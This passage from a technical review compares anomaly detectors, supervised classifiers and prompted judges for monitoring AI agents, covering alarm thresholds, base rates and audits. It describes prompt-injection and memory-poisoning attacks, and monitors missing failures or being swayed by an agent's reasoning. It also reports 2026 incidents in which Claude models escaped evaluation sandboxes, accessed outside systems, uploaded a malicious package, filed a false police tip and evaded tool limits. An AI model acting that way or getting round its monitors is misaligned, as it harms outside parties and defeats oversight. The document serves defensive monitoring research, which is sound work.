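Naagarajan and Streif also trained a supervised probe on activations and report that it did worse than the distance, with an AUROC of 0.793 compared with 0.842, on a separate set of 165 runs with only 21 successes. The comparison is not quite fair, because they tested the probe on runs it had not trained on but scored the 21 successes with a distance fitted to those same successes. When they left each success out of the reference set before scoring it, the distance had an AUROC of 0.781, practically equal to the probe's.

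Labels also added little when used to combine signals. A combination of activations, text embeddings and tool errors had an AUROC of 0.862 with weights learned from labels and 0.859 with equal weights.

These results are weak evidence about unforeseen failures because the probe's training data contained the same kinds of failure as its test data. The dataset was also unusual in having 144 failures and only 21 successes, whereas most operators have many successful runs and few failures. That more typical balance would give an anomaly detector a better reference set and a probe fewer failures to learn from.

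With thresholds set to flag 10% of successes, activations and text embeddings disagreed on 46 of the 144 failures. Activations caught some calls with made-up details, such as an attempt to change order #W0000000, that text embeddings missed because the wording was ordinary. Text embeddings caught some runs in which the agent's only step was transferring the customer to a human. The activation detector missed these because a single step gives it little to measure.

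Adding nine failed runs to the 21 successes in the reference set, to represent undetected failures, barely changed the activation detector's AUROC (0.849) but lowered the text detector's from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation reference averages over steps, and most steps in an abandoned run are normal. The text reference uses one embedding per run, so each failure shifts it more. A failure that affected every step would probably contaminate the activation reference too.

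### Monitors that use examples of failure

Monitors described as "anomaly detection" vary widely in how much they use examples of failure. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term for a supervised classifier. They took good runs from an existing collection, then had a language model insert an error at a chosen step and write the rest of the run. The errors were failing the task, taking needless detours, and carrying on when the task was impossible or already finished. Pairing each faulty run with its original gave 63,484 labelled runs, and they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 90% of them.

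On the remaining runs, the trained model's F1 scores for normal and faulty runs averaged 81.8%, compared with 70.4% without this training. It also identified the faulty step 53.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. Pairing controls for differences between tasks, but not for length or style. Detours make runs longer, and the classifier could learn to recognise the writing of the model that produced the faulty endings.

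In another experiment, Liu and colleagues removed all tasks set in simulated physical environments from the training data. F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% when they were included. The classifier therefore transfers well to new tasks. However, the training data still contained all three types of error, so the experiment does not test how well the classifier detects a new type.

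Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 good plans but used faulty ones to set its threshold. GPT-5 made each faulty plan by adding one to three steps to a good one, so each is longer than its original. Advani reports no baseline that uses only plan length, so it is unclear how much of Trajectory Guard's F1 score of 0.92 comes from length. A prompted judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had an F1 score of 0.95 on the same plans but took about 600 milliseconds per plan, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard.

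Advani also tested the detector on failures that GPT-5 had not written. It caught 86% of 3,802 failed runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failed runs by groups of agents. Neither set contains normal runs, so the false positive rate is unknown. Both sets come from sources absent from the reference data, so the detector might flag normal runs from them almost as often.

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, trained autoencoders on about 2,000 harmless runs for each of several multi-agent applications. One autoencoder reconstructs operational measurements, such as duration and the number of words generated. Another reconstructs embeddings of the agents' messages, and a third combines the two. They chose the alarm threshold using 100 harmless runs and 100 failed runs of the same type as those in the test, so the detector relied partly on labels.

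The table compares the combined detector with a GPT-4o judge. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction that comes either directly from the user or indirectly through a web page. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information in a database that the agents consult.

| Failure | Recall, autoencoder | False positive rate, autoencoder | Recall, judge | False positive rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
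| Hallucination | 64.6% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 6.4% |
| Bias | 65.4% | 32.6% | 92.6% | 11.2% |
| Direct prompt injection | 84.2% | 23.8% | 90.3% | 49.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 94.2% | 6.0% | 96.6% | 87.2% |
| Memory poisoning | 60.8% | 65.4% | 89.0% | 29.6% |

The judge was clearly better on bias and memory poisoning, which change message content more than how the agents work. On memory poisoning, the combined autoencoder flagged harmless runs more often than poisoned ones. The message autoencoder alone did better, with 71.2% recall and a 28.2% false positive rate, so adding the operational measurements made detection worse.

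The autoencoder did best on indirect prompt injection, where the malicious page sent the agent through a series of deceptive links. That changes the sequence of events in an obvious way. LogBERT, a detector that models only the order of events in a log, was slightly more accurate on these runs than the combined autoencoder (95.9% compared with 94.1%), so a detector can do well on this attack without understanding what the agents wrote.

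Even with no false alarms from new tasks or new agents, the combined detector's average false positive rate was 26.7%, which would be far too high for most operators.

### Injected and natural failures

Dubey's main monitors used only healthy runs, though a hybrid version also used labelled runs to weight its two scores. The monitors did much worse on failures that arose naturally than on injected ones. AUROC on the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so healthy runs usually scored as more abnormal than failed ones. The monitors caught one of three runs in which the agent made up information. They missed all seven runs in which the agent stopped, whereas a five-line check for an empty final step or an unanswered tool call caught all of them. There were few natural failures, but the result fits the evidence from SILENT-Bench that omissions are hard to detect. A run that stops early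 also leaves little time for a cumulative score to rise, which might explain why AUROC was below 0.5.

Dubey then applied the monitors to two collections of runs from other researchers. On AFTraj-2K, AUROC was 0.745, but at a 5% false positive rate recall was only 4.8%, no better than raising alarms at random. In that collection, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, so the cumulative score rarely reached the threshold in time. On ATBench, a collection of safe and unsafe runs, one monitor caught 31.1% of the unsafe ones. It caught 50.8% of those in which the agent took actions with excessive privileges but only 3.8% of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

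A prompted judge had different strengths from Dubey's monitor. On one set of runs, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught every change of goal but only 18% of corrupted-content cases, while the monitor caught every corrupted-content case. Overall, the judge caught 54.8% of failures with a false positive rate of 5.2%.

Simple rules beat the statistical monitor when Dubey could state what a correct run must contain. One rule recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another checked that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures without flagging any of 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures with a false positive rate of 17%. Such rules work very well for failures that violate a known requirement, but someone has to identify that requirement in advance.

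### Compromised agents in a group

Some experiments on groups of agents test the detection of unforeseen failures more directly, because they train a classifier on one attack and test it on another. In these groups, several language-model agents exchange messages before giving a joint answer. An attacker takes control of a few agents, and the monitor has to identify which ones.

G-Safeguard is a classifier for this problem that learns from agents labelled normal or compromised. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, compared it with a detector that uses only normal interactions. BlindGuard describes each agent by an embedding of its own reply, the average for the agents it communicates with and the average for the whole group. To replace labelled attacks, Miao and colleagues made artificial ones by adding noise to normal embeddings:

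x̃ = x + α‖x‖u,

where u is a random direction and α sets the size of the change. They then trained a network to give normal agents similar representations and the corrupted ones different representations. In Steinwart and colleagues' terms, this is a deliberate choice of background distribution, in which attacks are equally likely to shift a reply in any direction.

The next table gives AUROC for detecting attacks that plant false memories, in agent groups that each use one of four communication patterns. In the middle column, G-Safeguard's training data contained prompt injections but no memory attacks.

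| Communication pattern | G-Safeguard, trained on memory attacks | G-Safeguard, trained on prompt injection | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.947 | 0.596 | 0.733 |
| Tree | 0.938 | 0.604 | 0.787 |
| Star | 0.964 | 0.640 | 0.756 |
| Random | 0.956 | 0.604 | 0.782 |

Labels helped a lot on a known attack but much less on a new one, where BlindGuard did better with every communication pattern. The theory predicts this, but the evidence comes from a single pair of attacks, and BlindGuard's AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 is modest. Across all the attacks in the main comparison, BlindGuard scored between 0.596 and 0.938, while G-Safeguard with suitable labels scored at least 0.938.

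The experiment also sidesteps the problem of false alarms, because exactly three agents were compromised in every group and both systems always flagged the three with the highest scores. In a group without an attacker, either system used this way would isolate three uncompromised agents.

BlindGuard's score also assumes that most agents are honest. It is the negative of an agent's average similarity to the group:

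sᵢ = −(1/N) Σⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where z is an agent's learned representation and N is the number of agents. Suppose a group has eight agents, three of them compromised, and similarity is 0.9 between agents on the same side and 0.1 between agents on opposite sides. Counting each agent's similarity of 1 with itself, honest agents average 0.61 and compromised ones 0.41, so the compromised agents get the higher anomaly scores. If five are compromised, the figures are reversed and the detector flags the honest agents.

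Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, later tested both systems alongside their own, which is an autoencoder trained only on harmless interactions. SAIGuard estimates how a message would affect the group and can block or rewrite it before delivery. The other systems isolate an agent after it has produced a harmful reply. Averaged over four types of attack, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

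| Defence | Uses labelled attacks? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.6% |
| BlindGuard | No | 20.3% |
| G-Safeguard | Yes | 17.4% |
| XG-Guard | No | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | No | 5.4% |

Two systems that use no labelled attacks therefore did better than the supervised one. But the attack success rate depends on both detection and what a system does after an alarm. Much of SAIGuard's advantage may come from acting before delivery, which any accurate detector could do in principle.

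The results for BlindGuard and G-Safeguard also differ greatly between the two studies. Both studies tested memory attacks from the same source on agents based on GPT-4o mini, using the same four communication patterns. In Miao and colleagues' tests, the attacks' success rate averaged 22.8% without a defence, 8.4% with BlindGuard and 3.9% with G-Safeguard. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it was 51.2% without a defence and almost 40% with either system. Details of the setup evidently affect the success rate more than the choice between these two defences does.

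### New ways to explore a service

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) studied larger groups, in which up to 10,000 accounts each send a few valid requests and together map out an online service. Scripts, not language models, controlled the accounts. The researchers trained their detectors on two ways of coordinating the accounts and kept five others for testing only. They set every alarm threshold on 299 separate streams of harmless traffic.

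One detector uses Gaussian distributions to estimate the likelihood ratio between known attacks and harmless traffic. Another adds up a version of this ratio over time with CUSUM. A third measures how systematically the accounts explore the service, using a fixed formula with hand-chosen weights.

| Detector | Known attacks caught | New attacks caught | False positive rate | AUROC on new attacks |
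|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 100% | 3.0% | 0% | 0.748 |
| Fixed formula | 93.8% | 7.5% | 0.6% | 0.761 |
| CUSUM | 75.0% | 20.5% | 1.3% | 0.703 |
| CUSUM on a combined score | 48.8% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 0.728 |

The fall from 100% to 3.0% is large. CUSUM's better result on new attacks is not evidence for learning from harmless data alone, because its likelihood ratio comes from the same known attacks. CUSUM adds the ability to accumulate weak evidence, but has a slightly higher false positive rate. A kernel-based detector fitted only to harmless traffic raised no alarms on any attack because its threshold was too high.

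The fixed formula's recall also dropped, from 93.8% to 7.5%, even though Tavakkoli and colleagues did not fit its weights to any attacks. This suggests that the fall also happened because some of the new attacks are harder to detect. One hides its accounts among harmless ones that make up 80% of the group, and another mixes its requests with requests for popular pages. The 3.0% therefore reflects both missing training examples and better camouflage.

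The likelihood ratio still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the new attacks, so it ranked many of them above harmless traffic, but few scored high enough to trigger an alarm. In a separate analysis of completed runs, Tavakkoli and colleagues withheld one way of coordinating the accounts at a time and trained on the other six. The likelihood ratio then caught 19.6% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. The thresholds in this analysis were set using much less data, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 3.0%.

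Accumulating evidence worked best with very large groups. With 10,000 accounts, CUSUM on the combined score caught 85.7% of attacks without a false alarm. With 1,000 accounts it caught 31.4%, and with 100 or fewer it was ineffective.

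## Setting alarm thresholds when failures are rare

In most of the experiments described so far, failures were far more common than an operator would expect in practice. In SILENT-Bench, for example, 90% of the runs failed. If agents fail only once in several thousand runs, nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a share π of all runs are failures. The monitor correctly flags a share π × recall of all runs and wrongly flags a share (1 − π) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, as Bayes' rule states:

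precision = π·recall / [π·recall + (1 − π)·FPR].

Dividing real alarms by false ones gives a simpler form:

real alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × [recall / FPR].

If one run in 10,000 is a failure, recall must be about 10,000 times the false positive rate for half of the alarms to be real. Even a monitor that catches every failure would need a false positive rate no higher than about 0.01%.

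In this example, an operator has 1,000,000 runs, 100 of which are failures. The table uses invented error rates for a harm classifier with a strict threshold and an anomaly detector with a looser one. In the last row, a second reviewer reads every run the anomaly detector flags and forwards 90% of the real failures and 2% of the false alarms.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
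|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier | 40% | 0.1% | 40 | about 1,000 | 3.8% |
| Anomaly detector | 60% | 1% | 60 | about 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Anomaly detector and second reviewer | 54% | 0.02% | 54 | about 200 | 21% |

The second reviewer improves the ratio of real to false alarms by a factor of 45 (0.9 divided by 0.02) and loses only six failures. But it has to read about 10,000 runs, so in practice it would probably have to be a language model.

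It may be too optimistic to assume that a second reviewer would pass on only 2% of false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a prompted judge released by Meta that checks whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck caught 88% of hijacked runs on the benchmark AgentDojo and flagged 3.8% of harmless ones. On a second benchmark, AgentDrift, it caught 87% but flagged 31% of harmless runs, some of which were deliberately difficult. A second reviewer with the AgentDojo rates would leave about 53 failures among 430 alarms, a precision of 12%. With the AgentDrift rates, precision would be under 2%. The real figures could be worse, because runs that an anomaly detector flags are probably harder to judge than ordinary harmless ones.

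An alarm's precision is higher on a test set with many failures than in use where failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif's equally weighted combination of signals had 63% recall at a 10% false positive rate. Its precision was 98% on their data, where 87% of runs were failures. They calculate that precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

Precision also depends on the share of difficult harmless runs. At the same 2% attack rate, the precision of one of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% as that share varied.

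### From review capacity to a threshold

An operator can start from the number of alarms people have time to review. If a team can review R out of N runs and failures are rare, the false positive rate has to be at most about R/N. With 200 reviews per million runs, the limit is about 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the 1% that many experiments use.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and level of risk. If the queue exceeds it, the operator should slow or pause low-priority agents, or add reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers are likely to spend less time on each alarm and miss more failures.

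The next step is to find the score threshold that produces this number of alarms. Because almost all live traffic is harmless, the operator can score a million recent runs without labelling them and set the threshold just below the 200th highest score. This sets the number of alarms but doesn't ensure that they flag real failures. Abbasi and colleagues tried a similar correction on agents with unfamiliar tools, using 200 unlabelled runs. It reduced one detector's false positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, but another detector's recall fell to 12–27% when they assumed a 2% attack rate.

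If the operator wants a guarantee instead of an estimate, the held-back set of safe runs has to be large. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent safe cases as

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate exceeds it. With δ at 5%, a 5% limit needs 59 cases and a 0.02% limit needs about 15,000. Even then, the threshold has to be the highest score among them. The cases must also come from the same distribution as live traffic, and repeated runs of one task do not count as independent. In one of Gao's experiments, on business software, there were only 23 independent safe cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold at all.

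A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test can still raise many in use. One of Abbasi and colleagues' text classifiers flagged 76% of attacks and none of 825 harmless runs, but its true false positive rate could still be about 0.4%. At those rates, a million runs with 100 failures would produce 76 real alarms and about 4,000 false ones.

Some monitors have no threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless runs in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They prompted one judge to read the whole conversation and rate the intent behind it. On runs with malicious instructions hidden in tool results, this judge flagged at least 63% of the harmless runs at every threshold, although the agent had refused the instructions in all of those runs. When the researchers asked the same model to rate only the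 agent's current action, it caught 99.7% of harmful runs within the 10% limit. For the models they ran themselves, they also averaged five ratings per message, which gives finer scores and so more thresholds to choose from.

Even if a team has the capacity to review every alarm, doing so may not be worthwhile. If a review takes c hours and a missed failure does harm equivalent to L hours of work, a review is worthwhile on average when precision × L is greater than c. Suppose each review takes half an hour. At the anomaly detector's precision of 0.6%, reading every alarm would be justified only if a missed failure did harm equivalent to at least 84 hours of work. After the second reviewer, 2.4 hours would be enough.

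This calculation assumes that catching a failure prevents all the harm it would cause, but the benefit depends on what happens after the alarm. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) analyses monitors that restart the agent. Such a monitor, at 90% accuracy, can lower the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending on how likely the new attempt is to succeed.

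### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The range from 0% to 0.02% contributes at most 0.0002 to that average. Two monitors can therefore have almost the same AUROC even if, at false positive rates the team can handle, one catches most failures and the other catches none.

Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo that predicted whether an agent would follow an instruction hidden in a tool result. The agent attempted each task ten times, and the probe's AUROC over single attempts was 0.922. Gao set a threshold intended to raise false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, counting a false alarm if any safe attempt exceeded it. At this threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds intended to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks, raised them on 18.7% and 20.0%.

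A monitor with a higher AUROC can be less useful. In another of Gao's experiments, a probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Training the probe specifically for false positive rates below 10% reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for a 10% limit, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. With a 5% limit, the same approach reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, so this kind of training needs testing at the threshold the operator will use.

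Prompted judges have a similar problem. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a model reason before giving a verdict improves overall accuracy but can reduce recall at very low false positive rates.

### Comparing detectors at equal review cost

In the worked example, the anomaly detector catches 60 failures and the classifier catches 40, but the anomaly detector produces ten times as many alarms. A fair comparison gives both the same review budget. If each monitor's scores are normally distributed for harmless runs and for failures, with the same spread but a higher average for failures, the error rates in the example determine recall at other thresholds.

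| False positive rate | Recall, harm classifier | Recall, anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 30% |
| 1% | 70% | 60% |

Under this assumption, the classifier is better at both rates, and the anomaly detector's apparent advantage came entirely from its looser threshold. Real scores rarely follow such neat distributions, and one monitor may be better at 0.1% and the other at 1%. Evaluators therefore need to measure recall at the rate the operator can tolerate, and to measure it separately for withheld failure types, because a classifier can have higher total recall while catching only familiar failures.

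The comparison should also include a simple baseline, such as treating each refusal by the monitored model as an alarm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the monitored model refused. With false alarms matched, the monitors worked no better than this baseline.

Systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

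### The parallel with network intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced these problems long before AI agents existed. Their main alternative to anomaly detection was signature detection, which compares network traffic or system logs with patterns from known attacks. Beznosov explains in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012) that signatures usually have a very low false positive rate but catch only known attacks. Anomaly detectors can catch new ones, but their alerts are difficult to explain. Like signatures, harm classifiers depend on known cases, although they can generalise further than a fixed pattern.

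Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a system that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.001%, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Reducing recall to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would lower it to 2%. Axelsson concluded that intrusion detectors are limited mainly by how well they suppress false alarms, and expected most operators to lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. Even the best row of the worked example fails that standard, since 79% of its alarms are false.

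Ten years later, Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed in *Outside the Closed World* that operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite much research. Three of the reasons they gave apply to agents with little change.

A security analyst has to investigate every false alarm, whereas a shop loses little by recommending the wrong book. Reading a long agent run can take even longer than checking a network connection.

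Normal activity also varies enormously, and agent activity may well vary even more, since what counts as normal depends on the task. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI in which nearly half of respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at defining and maintaining a baseline of normal agent activity. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective. The vendor has a commercial interest in the subject and respondents rated their own organisations, so the survey is only a rough sign of current practice.

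The third reason is that sound evaluation is difficult. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. None varied this share. In their own tests, every detector trained on AgentDrift was close to chance on AgentDojo, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. One, a text classifier, had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, largely because the software that generated the data used different templates for attacks and harmless runs.

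Sommer and Paxson also pointed to a lack of training data. This is less of a problem when monitoring agents, because operators can record every run and repeat tasks in a simulated environment, although they still have few real failures.

Language models do the most to weaken the remaining reason, which Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. A network detector could flag an unusual connection, but an analyst still had to work out whether it mattered. An agent run is mostly text and includes the user's request, so a language model can read it and judge whether a strange action served that request. AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on the benchmark, although Meta had evaluated its prompt there and may have refined it based on the results.

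However, better interpretation does not remove the base-rate problem. Using Llama 3.3 70B, AlignmentCheck flagged 17% of harmless AgentDojo runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be real.

Researchers have also started to build separate tools for sorting alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) tested one on 4,054 alarms from two agent monitors. With review limited to the top 5% of its ranking, the tool found 42% more false alarms than an earlier method. But only 638 of the alarms (16%) were false, so the test is weak evidence of how the tool would perform when 99% of alarms are false.

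An AI reviewer may also stop checking if it expects to find nothing. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed drafts for errors. Its instructions said that each check took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The model almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near 4.5%. If an operator tells such a reviewer that 0.6% of alarms are real, it might check none of them, unless the instructions also state a realistic loss from a missed failure.

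### Estimating how many failures the monitor misses

Reviewing alarms lets the operator estimate precision, but recall also depends on failures among the runs that nobody reviewed. The most direct way to look for those failures is to audit a random sample of unflagged runs.

An audit that finds nothing still leaves considerable uncertainty. If a share q of unflagged runs are failures, the chance of finding none in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

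q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Suppose the anomaly detector in the worked example has caught 60 failures, and people then audit 3,000 of the roughly 990,000 unflagged runs without finding another. The upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged runs is then 0.1%, so the detector could have missed nearly 1,000 failures, and its recall could be as low as 6%. To show that it missed at most 40, which would put recall at 60% or higher, auditors would have to read about 74,000 runs without finding a failure. If it had missed 40, they would expect to find three in a sample that large, so confirming 60% recall would take an even bigger audit.

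These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the upper limit doubles. In a study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for specific evidence.

Auditors can use their time better by sampling more heavily from runs that scored just below the threshold. Suppose they read 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs and find two failures. This suggests about 20 failures in that group, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 72. If they also read 1,000 of the other 980,000 runs and find none, up to 2,900 failures could remain there. Score-based sampling therefore doesn't help auditors find failures that the detector scores as entirely normal.

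An operator can estimate recall from a small number of cases by planting synthetic failures, because the operator already knows where they are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting them into the stream of cases that people review and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The same method tests the whole monitoring system if the operator inserts the failures into the detector's input. If the system catches 30 of 50 planted failures, estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%.

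The drawback is that someone had to think of each planted failure. The rules for tests on withheld failure types apply here too. Even a test that follows them may overstate recall, because real failures may be harder to notice than planted ones.

A third way to estimate the total number of failures is to compare what two monitors catch. If one catches 40 failures, the other catches 60, and 24 are caught by both, the estimated total is 40 × 60 / 24 = 100. Together the monitors caught 76 distinct failures, so they missed about 24. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. If both tend to miss the same failures, the estimate is too low.

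## Using both methods in deployment

In the second half of 2026, AI developers disclosed a series of agent failures, one of them more than seven months after it happened. People found several only by searching stored runs. How the failures were found affects how an operator should combine harm classifiers, anomaly detectors and human review.

### How failures came to light in 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. By July 24, staff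 had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it was able to reach had noticed any of the incidents before the review.

In part of one incident, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's own automated security systems removed it in less than an hour. Malicious packages are a known harm, so PyPI could catch this one without knowing that an AI agent had written it. However, Anthropic learned of the incident only from its July review.

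That review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for closer review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Those incidents involved seven runs, so fewer than one in a million of the transcripts Claude reviewed belonged to a serious incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer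 could run a search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions from evaluations and internal use. Claude models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

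Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted an invented tip through the police department's form on July 18, 12 weeks before Anthropic disclosed it. The police said the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed a different set of failures in its own cybersecurity tests and reported them on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 runs were affected. The institute's search was much easier than Anthropic's because it had few runs to check and many of them contained failures.

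These cases are not a fair test of either detection method. The models in the four incidents ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses, because the evaluations were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that for most evaluations, the company had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. If a reviewer samples a share s of runs, the chance of including at least one of k failed runs is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A 10% sample would have a 10% chance of including an incident confined to one run, as three of the four were, and a 34% chance of including one spread over four runs.

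The searches also began only after people knew what to look for. A filter that selects transcripts containing web addresses can find many kinds of harm on the internet, but it will miss an agent that falsifies results inside a sealed environment. The sweep's result is therefore reassuring mainly about failures similar to the four incidents.

Whether the incidents were unforeseen depends on how broadly one defines the type of failure. Anthropic attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It had described milder forms of both before. However, it had never tested a model on an exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and that had no solution within the permitted scope.

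### Monitors applied to the incidents afterwards

Anthropic later ran several monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers are harm classifiers that block hacking requests in Anthropic's public products. The auto-mode classifier checks each action a coding agent proposes against a set of rules before the action runs. The offline monitor reads stored transcripts using a prompted judge, followed by a second filter.

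| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier, actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Incident flagged |

The cyber classifiers would have been little use for finding the failed runs, even though they look best in this table. They triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Their high recall comes from recognising the subject, but normal runs of the same evaluation start with similar instructions. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

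Auto mode mostly failed on the internal research model. Anthropic suggests this was because the run looked unusually like a regular exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to block those. An anomaly detector fitted to normal exercises could have had the same difficulty. However, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, so its count of contacted hosts might have stood out, but only if scans that large are rare in this kind of work.

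The offline monitor's results show how much an agent's written reasoning can affect a judge. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. The judge accepted this and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the share of actions the judge flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The internal research model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The judge probably caught that incident only because the model identified the harm in its reasoning.

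An operator should therefore have the judge read each selected run twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and raise an alarm if either reading flags the run. This doubles the number of judge calls and produces more false alarms, but neither version alone would have caught all three incidents.

Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviours in these incidents. It built those monitors afterwards to detect sandbox escapes, so this is evidence about a known failure. The models in its evaluations will encounter other situations that its tests do not cover, and the company says similar gaps probably remain.

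### Layered systems

Running a language model over every step of every run is expensive, so most large systems use a cheap layer to decide what the expensive layers read. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, a private preview for customers who run agents on its cloud platform, begins with statistics. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes the sequence:

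1. The agents record their prompts, responses and tool calls in logs and traces.
2. A lightweight first pass scans all of this traffic for statistical anomalies and flags unusual sessions.
3. A language model examines the flagged sessions in depth.
4. The system reports each finding with a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions. The findings appear alongside the customer's other security alerts.

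In one example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails, and no explicit rule forbids this. The number of calls can be a sign that the session is unusual, but whether it is harmful depends on who the user is and what they may do with the catalogue. The language model can judge this only if the operator gives it that information.

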